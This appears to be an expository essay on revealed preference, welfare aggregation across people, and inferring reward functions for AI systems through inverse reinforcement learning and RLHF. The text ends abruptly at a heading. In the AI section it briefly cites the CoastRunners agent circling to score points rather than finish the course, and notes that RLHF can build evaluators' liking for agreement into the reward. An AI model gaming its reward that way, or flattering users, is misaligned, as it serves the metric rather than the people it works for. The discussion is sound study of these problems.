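Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before the person acts. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or where its consistent preferences come from. Kahneman similarly argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. If attention explains why a customer takes the cake when it is at the front, it also explains why he takes the fruit when the fruit is there, so we don't need to assume he has a hidden capacity to choose the same thing both times.

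Infante and colleagues test the idea with a customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the available information. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his values may still not determine how to weigh health against enjoyment. He also feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by acting on that inclination. If there isn't one, Joe's choices would still depend on the display as much as before, even with all his errors removed.

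Inconsistent choices can expose people to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss, so a perfectly rational person might pick either cake or fruit and stick to it. Thoma takes this possibility seriously but agrees with Infante and colleagues that it doesn't rescue latent preferences. If SuperReasoner settles on fruit arbitrarily, his decision doesn't show that Joe preferred fruit all along. Savage's response to Allais raises a similar doubt. His preferences at first violated his own axioms, but he changed his mind after redescribing the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. Reflection made his preferences consistent, but he had already accepted the axioms and was looking for a way to comply with them. Someone who cared less about the axioms might have kept both original answers.

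Hausman defends purification as a way of measuring welfare because he thinks of preferences as judgements, which can be mistaken. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. He also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, and those are the cases in which Joe's inconsistency needn't be a mistake. *The econ within or the econ above* instead defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, meaning roughly that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to any reasoning process inside her. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but attitudes can usually be made to fit together in more than one way. A student who values a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling could become consistent by adopting either price, or one in between.

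Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method survives the criticism. She relies on Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). Bernheim agrees with the psychologists that people construct preferences when they have to choose, and thinks they construct them from their attitudes to taste, health, cost and so on. A choice is a mistake if the person has misdescribed the options, given the information available to her, and would otherwise have chosen differently. In Thoma's example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie for a worse dessert because she wrongly thinks the pie contains meat. We can ignore that choice because she is wrong only about how to get what she wants. Joe hasn't made an error of this kind, so both of his conflicting choices count, and cake and fruit stay unranked.

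On this interpretation, a gap in P\* reflects a real gap in what Joe wants, and an economist who filled it would be claiming to know more about Joe's interests than there is to know. This seems the right answer to Infante and colleagues, although it gives up the complete ranking that purification was supposed to produce. When there is such a gap, the cafeteria director still has to put something at the front, and she can't decide what by appealing to Joe's interests.

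### More options, or only choices

Robert Sugden would assess Joe's opportunities instead of asking what is best for him. Under the opportunity criterion in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), people are better off whenever they keep all their existing options and gain at least one more. His reasons are contractarian, meaning that he thinks institutions must be justifiable to each person who lives under them. He therefore addresses his recommendations to citizens rather than to a planner, and he maintains that opportunity comes before welfare on this approach. Joe can accept an arrangement that offers him both cake and fruit without knowing which he will want tomorrow.

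The criterion can't compare two sets of options unless one contains the other, so it doesn't rank an evening with only a piano against an evening with only a phone. It also seems to give the wrong answer when people want fewer options. Maya has asked her friend to keep her phone until morning, and on a strict reading of the criterion, this makes her evening worse. Sugden could reply that being able to hand over the phone is an extra option, and that Maya is responsible for how she uses it. But this doesn't help her if she regrets the arrangement at nine and demands the phone back, because her friend can then give her more options only by undoing her earlier choice. Thoma concludes that the case against latent preferences isn't strong enough to justify giving up the evaluation of outcomes. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies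 limitations of his alternative.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject any attempt to look behind choices. Beck calls their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) the "most infamous endorsement" of behaviourism about preference. They argue that economists use models to predict choices, not to describe the brain, so psychologists and neuroscientists can't refute the models by studying mental processes. As economists use the word "welfare", a change improves someone's welfare if she would choose it. They think that economists who try to discover what would really make people happy are doing a therapist's job.

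Gul and Pesendorfer's approach can account for temptation, which they modelled in earlier work through choices between menus. If Maya would rather face an evening with only a piano than one with a piano and a phone, an economist can represent that choice without claiming that either her earlier or her later self is the rational one. The approach also protects people from experts who mistake unusual tastes for errors. But defining welfare as what a person would choose doesn't help when she would choose one thing in the morning and another at nine in the evening. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that these are different choice problems, but a friend holding Maya's phone would still have to decide whether to give it to her.

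### People who limit their own phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied conflicts like Maya's in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on their Android phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could use the app to set themselves daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but access to the limits reduced their use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks.

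The economists also offered some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use during a three-week period. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others while the payments lasted. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that earlier use had increased later use. The economists estimate, using a model that includes both habit and temptation, that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps.

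The effect of the limits is good evidence that many people plan to do one thing tomorrow and then do another. Like Maya, they chose less scrolling in advance and more at the time. The 31 percent figure depends on the further assumption that the plan is the person's real preference and the extra scrolling is a departure from it. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would leave the two choices unranked unless we had a reason to distrust one of them. We have some reason here, because participants underestimated their own lack of self-control, but that explains only some of the extra use. Whichever choice we treat as the real preference, phone-use records, including those used to train engagement-ranking models, contain far more choices made at the time than in advance.

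### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a conflict that involves no lapse of self-control. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The stakes were real because the researchers would carry out some of the deactivations. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual reasoning from choices to welfare, both platforms were worth a good deal to their users.

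The researchers then asked the students what it would be worth to them if the others at their university deactivated their accounts too. Users would now *pay* to leave, an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. Many of them seem to use the platforms because being the only one absent is worse than being there with everyone else.

Both answers fit a single consistent ranking, so we have no error to subtract and no framing to classify as suspect. If we assign a value of $0 to everyone staying on TikTok, the average user values everyone leaving at $28 and leaving alone at −$59. A student deciding whether to open the app, however, can only choose between staying with everyone else and leaving alone. Her use of TikTok reveals that she prefers staying to leaving alone, but even a complete record of her use could not show that she would rather the whole campus gave up the app.

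## Adding utilities across people

On average, students would pay $28 for the whole campus to leave TikTok, but this doesn't show that the campus would be better off. Some students might lose a great deal, and a student with little money may offer only a few dollars for something that matters a lot to her. A utilitarian would instead add up everyone's gains and losses in utility. But we can't use a utility function constructed from one person's choices to compare her gains with anyone else's.

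### Why one person's scale is not enough

Suppose Maya's friend has a free evening and can play either duets with Maya or cards with her neighbour. Each woman has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for both plans.

| | Duets | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 6 | 3 |
| Neighbour | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |
| Total with the neighbour's utilities doubled | 10 | 11 |

If we double the neighbour's utilities, she still prefers cards and would accept the same gambles, but cards now have a higher total than duets. Adding 100 to both of her utilities would not have changed which total is higher, because it would raise both equally. As long as the same people exist whatever we do, the ranking of the totals depends on the unit of each person's scale but not on its zero point.

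In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, Broome explains that utilitarians need it to make sense to say, for example, that Maya would gain one and a half times as much from duets as her neighbour would from cards. The philosopher R. M. Hare treated the strength of a preference as something people experience, which might seem to provide a common measure. Broome replies that most preferences involve no experience. He would rather earn £120,000 a year than £119,950, and £119,950 than £119,900, but he doesn't have time to feel each of these preferences.

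### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but as Greaves points out, he never explained why they should add rather than combine the amounts in some other way. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that he thought supplied the missing reason. It concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
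- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, satisfies them too.
- If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is a version of the Pareto principle. Together, the three premises imply that we can choose a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for each person so that the better of two gambles overall is always the one with the higher expected total utility. Harsanyi stated the premises in terms of what individuals and society prefer. Broome (1987) reinterpreted the theorem in terms of people's good in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*.

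The proof first shows that overall utility can depend only on individual utilities. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, the Pareto premise makes them equally good. Broome (1990) sets out this step explicitly in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. The next step is to find how overall utility depends on the individual ones. For two people, write (1,0) for an outcome with utility 1 for the first person and 0 for the second. Suppose the overall ranking gives (0,0) a utility of 0, (1,0) a utility of 3 and (0,1) a utility of 2.

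If (1,0) has an overall utility of 3 and (0,1) has 2, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of ½ for each person and 2.5 overall. The outcome (½,½) gives each person ½ for certain. It is as good for each person as the toss, so it must be as good overall, with a utility of 2.5. Repeating this argument with other probabilities shows that overall utility is always 3u₁ + 2u₂. The weights must be positive because a gain for one person with no loss to the other is an overall improvement. Multiplying the first person's utilities by 3 and the second's by 2 changes nobody's preferences and makes overall utility a simple sum.

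However, the weights 3 and 2 came from the overall ranking we started with. Someone else could satisfy all the premises with weights of 1 and 5, and Maya's friend could satisfy them whether he played duets or cards. The theorem therefore shows that overall good is some weighted sum of people's utilities, but not how much weight each person should get. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi, who seemed to claim that he had established the unweighted sum.

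The premises are also open to dispute. The coin toss always leaves one person with 1 and the other with 0, while (½,½) leaves them equal. Anyone who values equality in itself will rank (½,½) higher and so reject the Pareto premise for gambles. Sen and the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether the overall ranking should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose two children equally need the only dose of a medicine, so that giving it to either is equally good. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to the first child, though many people think the toss would be fairer. A defender of the axiom could reply that never having had a chance is part of the outcome for the child who goes without. Like redescribing the prizes in Allais's lotteries, this saves the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail.

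### The Sen–Weymark objection

Even if we accept Harsanyi's premises and give everyone equal weight, the sum of utilities may not be the sum of welfare that utilitarians wanted. Sen in the 1970s, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to think that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure amounts of welfare. These utilities could rank outcomes correctly for each person but misstate how much better one outcome is than another. If each person's utility were the square root of her welfare, for example, one outcome could have a higher sum of utilities than another but less total welfare.

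| Welfare of the two people | Total welfare | Their utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | about 2.24 each | about 4.47 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome if she adds up welfare and the equal outcome if she adds up utility. Arrow observed that we could square a person's utilities without changing her behaviour, but here squaring them changes how we should distribute things between people.

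Harsanyi replied that if Sen accepted the premises, he would have to choose policies by adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities anyway. Refusing to call those utilities "welfare" would just be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this misses Sen's point, but it shows what a planner would give up by maximising total welfare instead. Suppose she can give two people 5 units of welfare each for certain, or toss a coin that gives them either 16 each or nothing. The toss has the higher expected total welfare, 16 rather than 10, but it gives each person an expected utility of 2, compared with 2.24 from the certain 5. If those utilities correctly rank gambles by how good they are for each person, a planner who chooses the toss is choosing the worse option for both people.

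Sen granted that social utility would be a weighted sum of individual utilities under Harsanyi's assumptions, and objected only to treating that result as a claim about welfare. But his objection depends on the numbers 16 and 5 having a meaning independent of choices between gambles. Sen suggested that such numbers reflect introspection about the size of the gaps in welfare.

Broome doubts that we have any clear idea of *how much* better one life is than another until we construct one. Despite his earlier complaint, he defends a theorist who chooses to measure good by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in his 2008 chapter. Suppose someone is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C, so she accepts two chances of getting C instead of B in exchange for one chance of getting A instead of B. Broome finds it natural to conclude that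 she prefers A to B twice as strongly as B to C, just as a weight that balances two identical weights is twice as heavy as each. Other scales are possible, but he thinks they are less natural.

Greaves compares the dispute to asking whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. If both boxes are cubes, the doorway must be twice as wide if "twice as big" means twice the edge length, but only about 1.26 times as wide if it means twice the volume. People can agree which of two boxes is bigger without choosing between these meanings. Greaves thinks the word "welfare" similarly had no settled scale before Harsanyi chose one, so she concludes that Sen and Weymark have no substantive disagreement with him.

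She has looked for a rival scale that doesn't simply transform von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. One could assume that welfare is happiness and count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. But there might be many more levels between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even when we would judge the gaps equally important. A scale based on gambles at least reflects how much the differences matter, because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking.

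If Greaves is right, the square-root example doesn't show that Harsanyi added up the wrong quantity, because there is no fact about whether the first person has 16 units or 4 until someone picks a scale. But her defence also makes his conclusion weaker support for Bentham. Overall good is additive partly because we chose a scale for people's good that makes it so, and the case for preferring (5, 5) to (16, 0) depends on the premises and the weights.

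### When people agree because their beliefs conflict

Harsanyi's proof assumes that everyone knows the objective probability of every event. In practice, people often disagree about probabilities, and they may make the same choice only because they disagree. Suppose two sisters have inherited a piano. Sharing it would have a utility of 6 for each of them. If they go to court, the winner will get 10 and the loser, who pays the costs, will get 0. Each sister thinks she has an 80 percent chance of winning, so she expects a utility of 8 from court and prefers it to sharing.

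Both sisters prefer court, so the Pareto premise implies that court is better overall. Yet exactly one of them will win, so if their utilities are comparable, court is certain to produce a total of 10, while sharing would produce 12. Economists call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The sisters both prefer court only because they have different estimates of the odds.

Broome explains that this conflict is general. In versions of the theorem where people form their own probabilities, all three premises can hold only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event. Better information won't always bring such agreement. In his later chapter, he gives the example of Scotland leaving the United Kingdom. This event has no objective probability, so even rational and well-informed people may disagree about how likely it is.

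Broome concludes that we should give up the Pareto premise for gambles and keep it only for complete histories of the world, which leave nothing uncertain. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont similarly argue that people should have the last word on their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. On this approach, we would ask each sister how much she values winning, losing and sharing, and use our own estimate of the odds.

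It can be hard to separate what someone wants from what she believes. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of a final outcome. But Broome notes that how much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how much you mind cramp depends on how likely you think you are to drown. Only a complete history is free of such uncertainty, and nobody has ever compared two complete histories.

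Harsanyi's proof fails without the Pareto premise for gambles, so utilitarians need another argument for adding utilities. They could, for example, keep the premise only for gambles whose probabilities everybody accepts, such as coin tosses. His argument would still establish a weighted sum for those gambles, and the planner could use her own probabilities for everything else. But overall good would then depend on the planner's beliefs as well as people's preferences.

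### Which preferences could enter the sum

Utilities inferred from a person's purchases are only ordinal, so it makes no sense to add them. Utilities inferred from her choices among gambles are cardinal, but those choices also reflect her beliefs. An economist who inferred utilities from the sisters' decision to sue, without allowing for their optimism, would overestimate how much each wants the whole piano.

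Adding up actual preferences also causes the double counting that Dworkin objected to. If a father's utility rises when his daughter recovers from an illness, her recovery adds to the family's total twice, once through her utility and once through his. Ideal preferences would correct the sisters' optimism, since a fully informed sister would not go to court if she were going to lose, but they would not remove the father's concern for his daughter.

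Broome considers a version of preference utilitarianism that avoids double counting by using only what a person would prefer, in ideal conditions, on behalf of herself as she actually is. These preferences are close to welfare preferences. But Broome questions how she would form them. If she asks which of two histories would be better for her, her preference depends on what is good for her, whereas preference utilitarianism requires the reverse. She would instead have to picture the two histories accurately and simply find herself preferring one, which Broome thinks is an implausible account of how people think about such choices.

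The difficulty disappears if, as Hausman and McPherson think, preferences are only evidence of welfare. Welfare preferences are therefore the best suited of the four kinds to a utilitarian sum. They also fit Broome's reading of Harsanyi's theorem, but they don't determine how a unit of Maya's utility compares with a unit of her neighbour's.

### Looking for a common unit

Harsanyi tried to find a common unit by asking people to compare what he called *extended alternatives*, each of which combines a person's objective position with her attitudes. For example, the friend would ask whether he would rather be Maya on an evening of duets or the neighbour on an evening of cards, in each case with that woman's tastes. If he also ranked gambles over such alternatives, expected utility theory would put both women's utilities on a single scale. Harsanyi used the same idea in a separate argument for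 utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer chooses between societies as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in them.

The resulting scale depends on who makes the comparison. Broome would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's, and he imagines many economists would say the opposite. Harsanyi answered that such differences have causes, and that people would agree if they included those causes in the comparison. Broome replies that this doesn't follow, because even if our birth signs caused our preferences, we might still disagree about which sign it was better to be born under.

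In another chapter of the collection edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Sugden argues that Harsanyi needs to assume that every fully described choice has a single rational answer, which any well-informed person would reach. Harsanyi gives no reason to accept this, and Sugden suspects that he unconsciously relies on some common measure of well-being other than preference. One of Harsanyi's own examples supports this suspicion. To compare his gain from a new car with his friend's gain from a new sailboat, Harsanyi imagines having the friend's skill and love of sailing, and asks how much utility the boat would bring him. Broome points out that this treats the benefit of the boat as existing before anyone has a preference between the two lives.

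Ken Binmore tries to derive the agreement from social evolution instead. He argues that if people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations, their comparisons will converge in the long run. But in his model, the comparisons they converge on give more weight to the preferences of people with more bargaining power. Broome objects that this could at best explain why people come to make certain comparisons, not show that the comparisons are correct.

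*Range normalisation* gives each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0, and places the rest between them according to her choices among gambles. It doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. If duets and cards are the only options, Maya and her neighbour each get 1 for their favourite and 0 for the other, so the friend faces a tie. With only two options, the method always amounts to a majority vote among those who aren't indifferent, however much is at stake for each voter.

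The result can also change when we add an option that nobody would pick. Suppose the friend could stay at home, which has a utility of 0 for Maya and 2 for her neighbour on their original scales. Maya's normalised utilities are now 1 for duets and ½ for cards, while her neighbour's are still 0 and 1, so cards win by 1½ to 1. We could prevent such changes by normalising over every life a person might lead, but then we would have to assume that the distance between the best and worst possible lives is the same for everyone. Equal ranges may be a fair way to give people an equal say, but that is a different aim from measuring how much they would gain.

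A direct measure of welfare would avoid both problems if we could find one. Greaves mentions the possibility that happiness depends on something physical, such as how fast certain neurons fire, which we could then compare across people. We would have to assume that welfare is happiness, and that an equal difference in firing matters equally in every brain. Sugden finds it incredible, given the known complexity of the brain, that the mind keeps a single account of its experiences. Harsanyi thought psychologists were very far from knowing enough to infer people's levels of satisfaction from general laws, so he relied on empathy. A non-hedonistic measure could combine health, friendship and other goods, but someone would have to decide how much each counts in different people's lives.

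In his chapter, Broome concludes that preference utilitarianism fails because preferences alone can't provide comparisons between people. To make these comparisons, a utilitarian needs another theory of what is good for people. His argument is convincing, since each proposal either adopts someone's view of what matters or adds an assumption that nobody's preferences support. Still, not all comparisons between people are arbitrary. Few would deny that a hundred dollars usually does more for someone who can barely afford food than for someone who is comfortable. Harsanyi compares judging between people to writing history, where a historian with strong political views can't escape them completely but can come reasonably close if she tries.

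Sometimes a rough comparison is enough. On the original scales, duets are better for Maya by 3 of her units, and cards are better for the neighbour by 2 of hers. If the friend is confident that one of the neighbour's units is worth no more than 1¼ of Maya's, the neighbour's gain from cards is worth at most 2½ of Maya's units, so he should play duets. If he thinks each of the neighbour's units could be worth as much as 2 of Maya's, the gain could be worth 4, and he can't tell which is better. To narrow the range, he would have to consider what company does for someone who has no other visitors, which he can't learn from either woman's choices.

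## Inferring an AI system's objective from human behaviour

An engineer who wants an AI system to help Maya has the same problem as her friend, but must express the answer in numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers train a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They often write the reward function by hand and can easily get it wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) cites the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent never finished the course because it could score more by going in circles and crashing.

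In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an engineer records what a person does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who try to recover people's aims from data, with engineers, who usually take the aim as given and compute how to achieve it. Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning are also trying to recover aims from data, so they face the difficulties of revealed preference.

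### The Boltzmann rule

To get from behaviour to reward, the engineer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces what she does. If the model says that Maya always takes the option with the highest reward, one evening of music conflicts with a hundred evenings of scrolling unless she is indifferent between them. Most researchers therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the *Boltzmann* model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its reward. For two options this gives

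P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

The number β stands for how rational the person is. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the better option almost every time. Turning the formula round gives the reward difference:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The reward difference is then about 1 divided by whatever β the engineer assumed.

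| Assumed β | R(A) − R(B) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers A |
| 0.5 | 2 | She prefers A, by twice as much |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers B |

All three rows predict that she will pick A 73% of the time, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Changing β from 1 to 0.5 only changes the unit of utility, but a negative β describes someone who tends to pick whatever she likes less, so it reverses the conclusion about which option she prefers. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, follow the usual practice of defining β as positive, which rules out the last row by assumption.

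Economists derived the same formula in a different way. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes models in which a person always maximises her utility, but her utility includes random shocks that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices obey the Boltzmann rule. She picks B 27% of the time in both versions, but in the engineer's version those choices are mistakes, while in the economist's she had some passing reason to want B.

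### The same rule in RLHF

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs written in response to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward function r to their judgements. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(output 1 over output 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(output 1) − r(output 2)))).

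This is the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1 and outputs in place of options. A neural network computes r, and engineers adjust the network until the predicted probabilities match the recorded judgements as closely as possible. They then train the language model to produce outputs with a high r.

The formula uses only differences in r, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would fit the judgements equally well. The formula also can't distinguish divided opinion from uncertainty. If 73% of evaluators always prefer the shorter of two answers and the rest always prefer the longer one, the fitted difference is 1, just as it would be if every evaluator had a 73% chance of preferring the shorter answer each time.

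The model treats evaluators' errors as random noise, which is most common when two outputs have nearly equal reward. It does not account for errors that consistently go in one direction. If evaluators tend to approve of answers that agree with them, agreement becomes part of the fitted reward.

### Four explanations of Maya's evenings

People often make consistent errors, so an engineer might try to learn those errors from behaviour too, instead of assuming a model of them in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong show why this fails. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns her reward function into behaviour, including her biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, would produce exactly that behaviour. Every reward function is compatible when paired with a planner that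 ignores it and copies what she does, so her behaviour alone can't show which reward function is hers.

Maya's diary shows that she scrolls when her phone is within reach, plays music when it isn't, and goes to bed when she has neither phone nor piano. Each of these pairs explains every entry.

| Maya's planner | Her reward function | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Leaving her evenings as they are |
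| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Making her do something else |
| Follows fixed habits and ignores reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Picks up the phone if it is in reach, and otherwise does what she likes best | Music 4, sleep 3, scrolling 2, visit 1 | Keeping the phone away from her |

The last row is the one her friend would recognise, but the diary supports it no more than the others. Even a complete record of what she would do in every situation, which Mindermann and Armstrong assume the engineer already has, would not single it out. They apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a wrong choice can turn out. Whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function that nobody has ruled out under which it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest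 shortfall that any behaviour could produce.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces any of the four pairs can also produce Maya's behaviour with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines are enough to turn a description of her behaviour into any of the first three pairs, so those three are about as simple as a pair can be.

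Mindermann and Armstrong think a realistic pair is more complex, because it must specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people offered for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to get both effects right. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When psychologists asked which answers to Allais's problem were rational, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

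Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it may be wrong. The shortest program that reproduces Maya's behaviour might work by representing what she likes and how her phone distracts her, since that is roughly how the behaviour came about. The first three pairs would then have to contain that program, and would be slightly longer than the realistic one. The realistic pair does tell us more, such as which evenings were mistakes, but a short program can have many consequences. They anticipate this objection and answer that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences. As they say, that is some evidence for the conjecture, but it does not prove it.

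Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives little protection against a complete reversal. Suppose Maya picks up the phone if it is in reach and otherwise does what she likes *least*, and her rewards are −4 for music, −3 for sleep, −2 for scrolling and −1 for the visit. This also fits the diary, and an assistant built on it would take her to the neighbour's every evening. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little to the program. A standard way of turning simplicity into probability is to halve a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a reversal that adds five bits is still 1/32 as likely as the original, which is a large risk of doing the opposite of what she wants.

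### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the engineer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that observing her behaviour could never establish. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. Everyone makes such assumptions about other people. The theorem applies to us as much as to machines, so since we often agree about who is acting irrationally, we must be starting from shared assumptions.

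Other evidence, such as what people say, can't replace assumptions about the planner, the process that turns a person's preferences into behaviour. Maya's complaints about her lost evenings suggest that she doesn't want to lose them. But complaining is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner would make her complain about whatever she enjoyed most. Her words count as evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. This modest assumption excludes many of the absurd pairs of planner and preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal assumptions, combined with data, will be enough.

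Researchers have had some success with approximate models. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Chan and colleagues tested many behavioural models from psychology in 2021. They found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

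The theorem therefore rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that the missing assumptions have to be controversial. Nobody seriously thinks that Maya always pursues what she likes least. People disagree about finer questions, such as whether the patient who gave losses extra weight was making a mistake, and more data won't settle those for an AI system or for her doctor.

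### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Even if the engineer knows the right behavioural model, several reward functions may produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate ask when this matters, since the differences are sometimes harmless. For example, if Maya got 5 extra units of reward for sitting down at the piano and lost 5 on getting up, her best plan would not change. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which changes the value of every action available in a situation by the same amount. If a person follows the Boltzmann rule and discounts the future *exponentially*, so that each further day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, her behaviour determines her reward function except for changes of this kind.

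Some errors in the model are harmless too. An engineer who assumes a β of 1 when the true value is 2 will infer reward differences twice as large as the true ones, but will still rank the options correctly. For a single choice between two options, the inferred ranking is correct as long as the person picks the better one more than half the time. Skalse and Abate (2024) show, for each of the standard models, exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model before the engineer draws a false conclusion about her reward function. They expect every model to be wrong to some extent, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who show that an error about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

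Ambiguity is a bigger problem when people's impatience is inconsistent over time. Psychologists have found that people discount *hyperbolically*, for example by giving a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In an example from Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper, someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the results (30). She can also go home at the start or after buying the membership, for a reward of 0. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

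Her behaviour depends on how she handles this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to her first plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy it. All three have the same reward function, but an engineer who assumed exponential discounting would misinterpret the naïve person's behaviour. An exponential discounter plans consistently and wouldn't pay for a membership and then go home, so the engineer would have to conclude that she made a random error or that she likes something about buying memberships or leaving gyms.

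Even an engineer who knows that she is naïve, and knows exactly how she discounts, can't work out what would be best for her. These two reward functions produce the same behaviour under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The second is constructed here for comparison.

| | Buying | Exercising | Results | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate's example | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise (total 13) |
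| Alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home (total 1) |

Under both reward functions, buying beats going home by 1 at the start, so she buys 73% of the time. Going home then beats exercising by 1, so she goes home 73% of the time. But under the first reward function she keeps missing out on exercise that she values highly, while under the second she likes owning a membership and gets nothing out of exercise. A helpful assistant would push her to exercise in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

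Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly any environment where the person's actions affect what happens next. If she gives a reward one step away a different weight from the one the engineer wants to use, no amount of data from that environment is enough to identify the best plan. A different environment can help. For example, if someone offered her the results without the exercise, her response would show whether she cared about them. But this works only because the engineer already knows her planner. If he doesn't, he still faces Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, even with data from new environments.

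### Utilities fitted to language models

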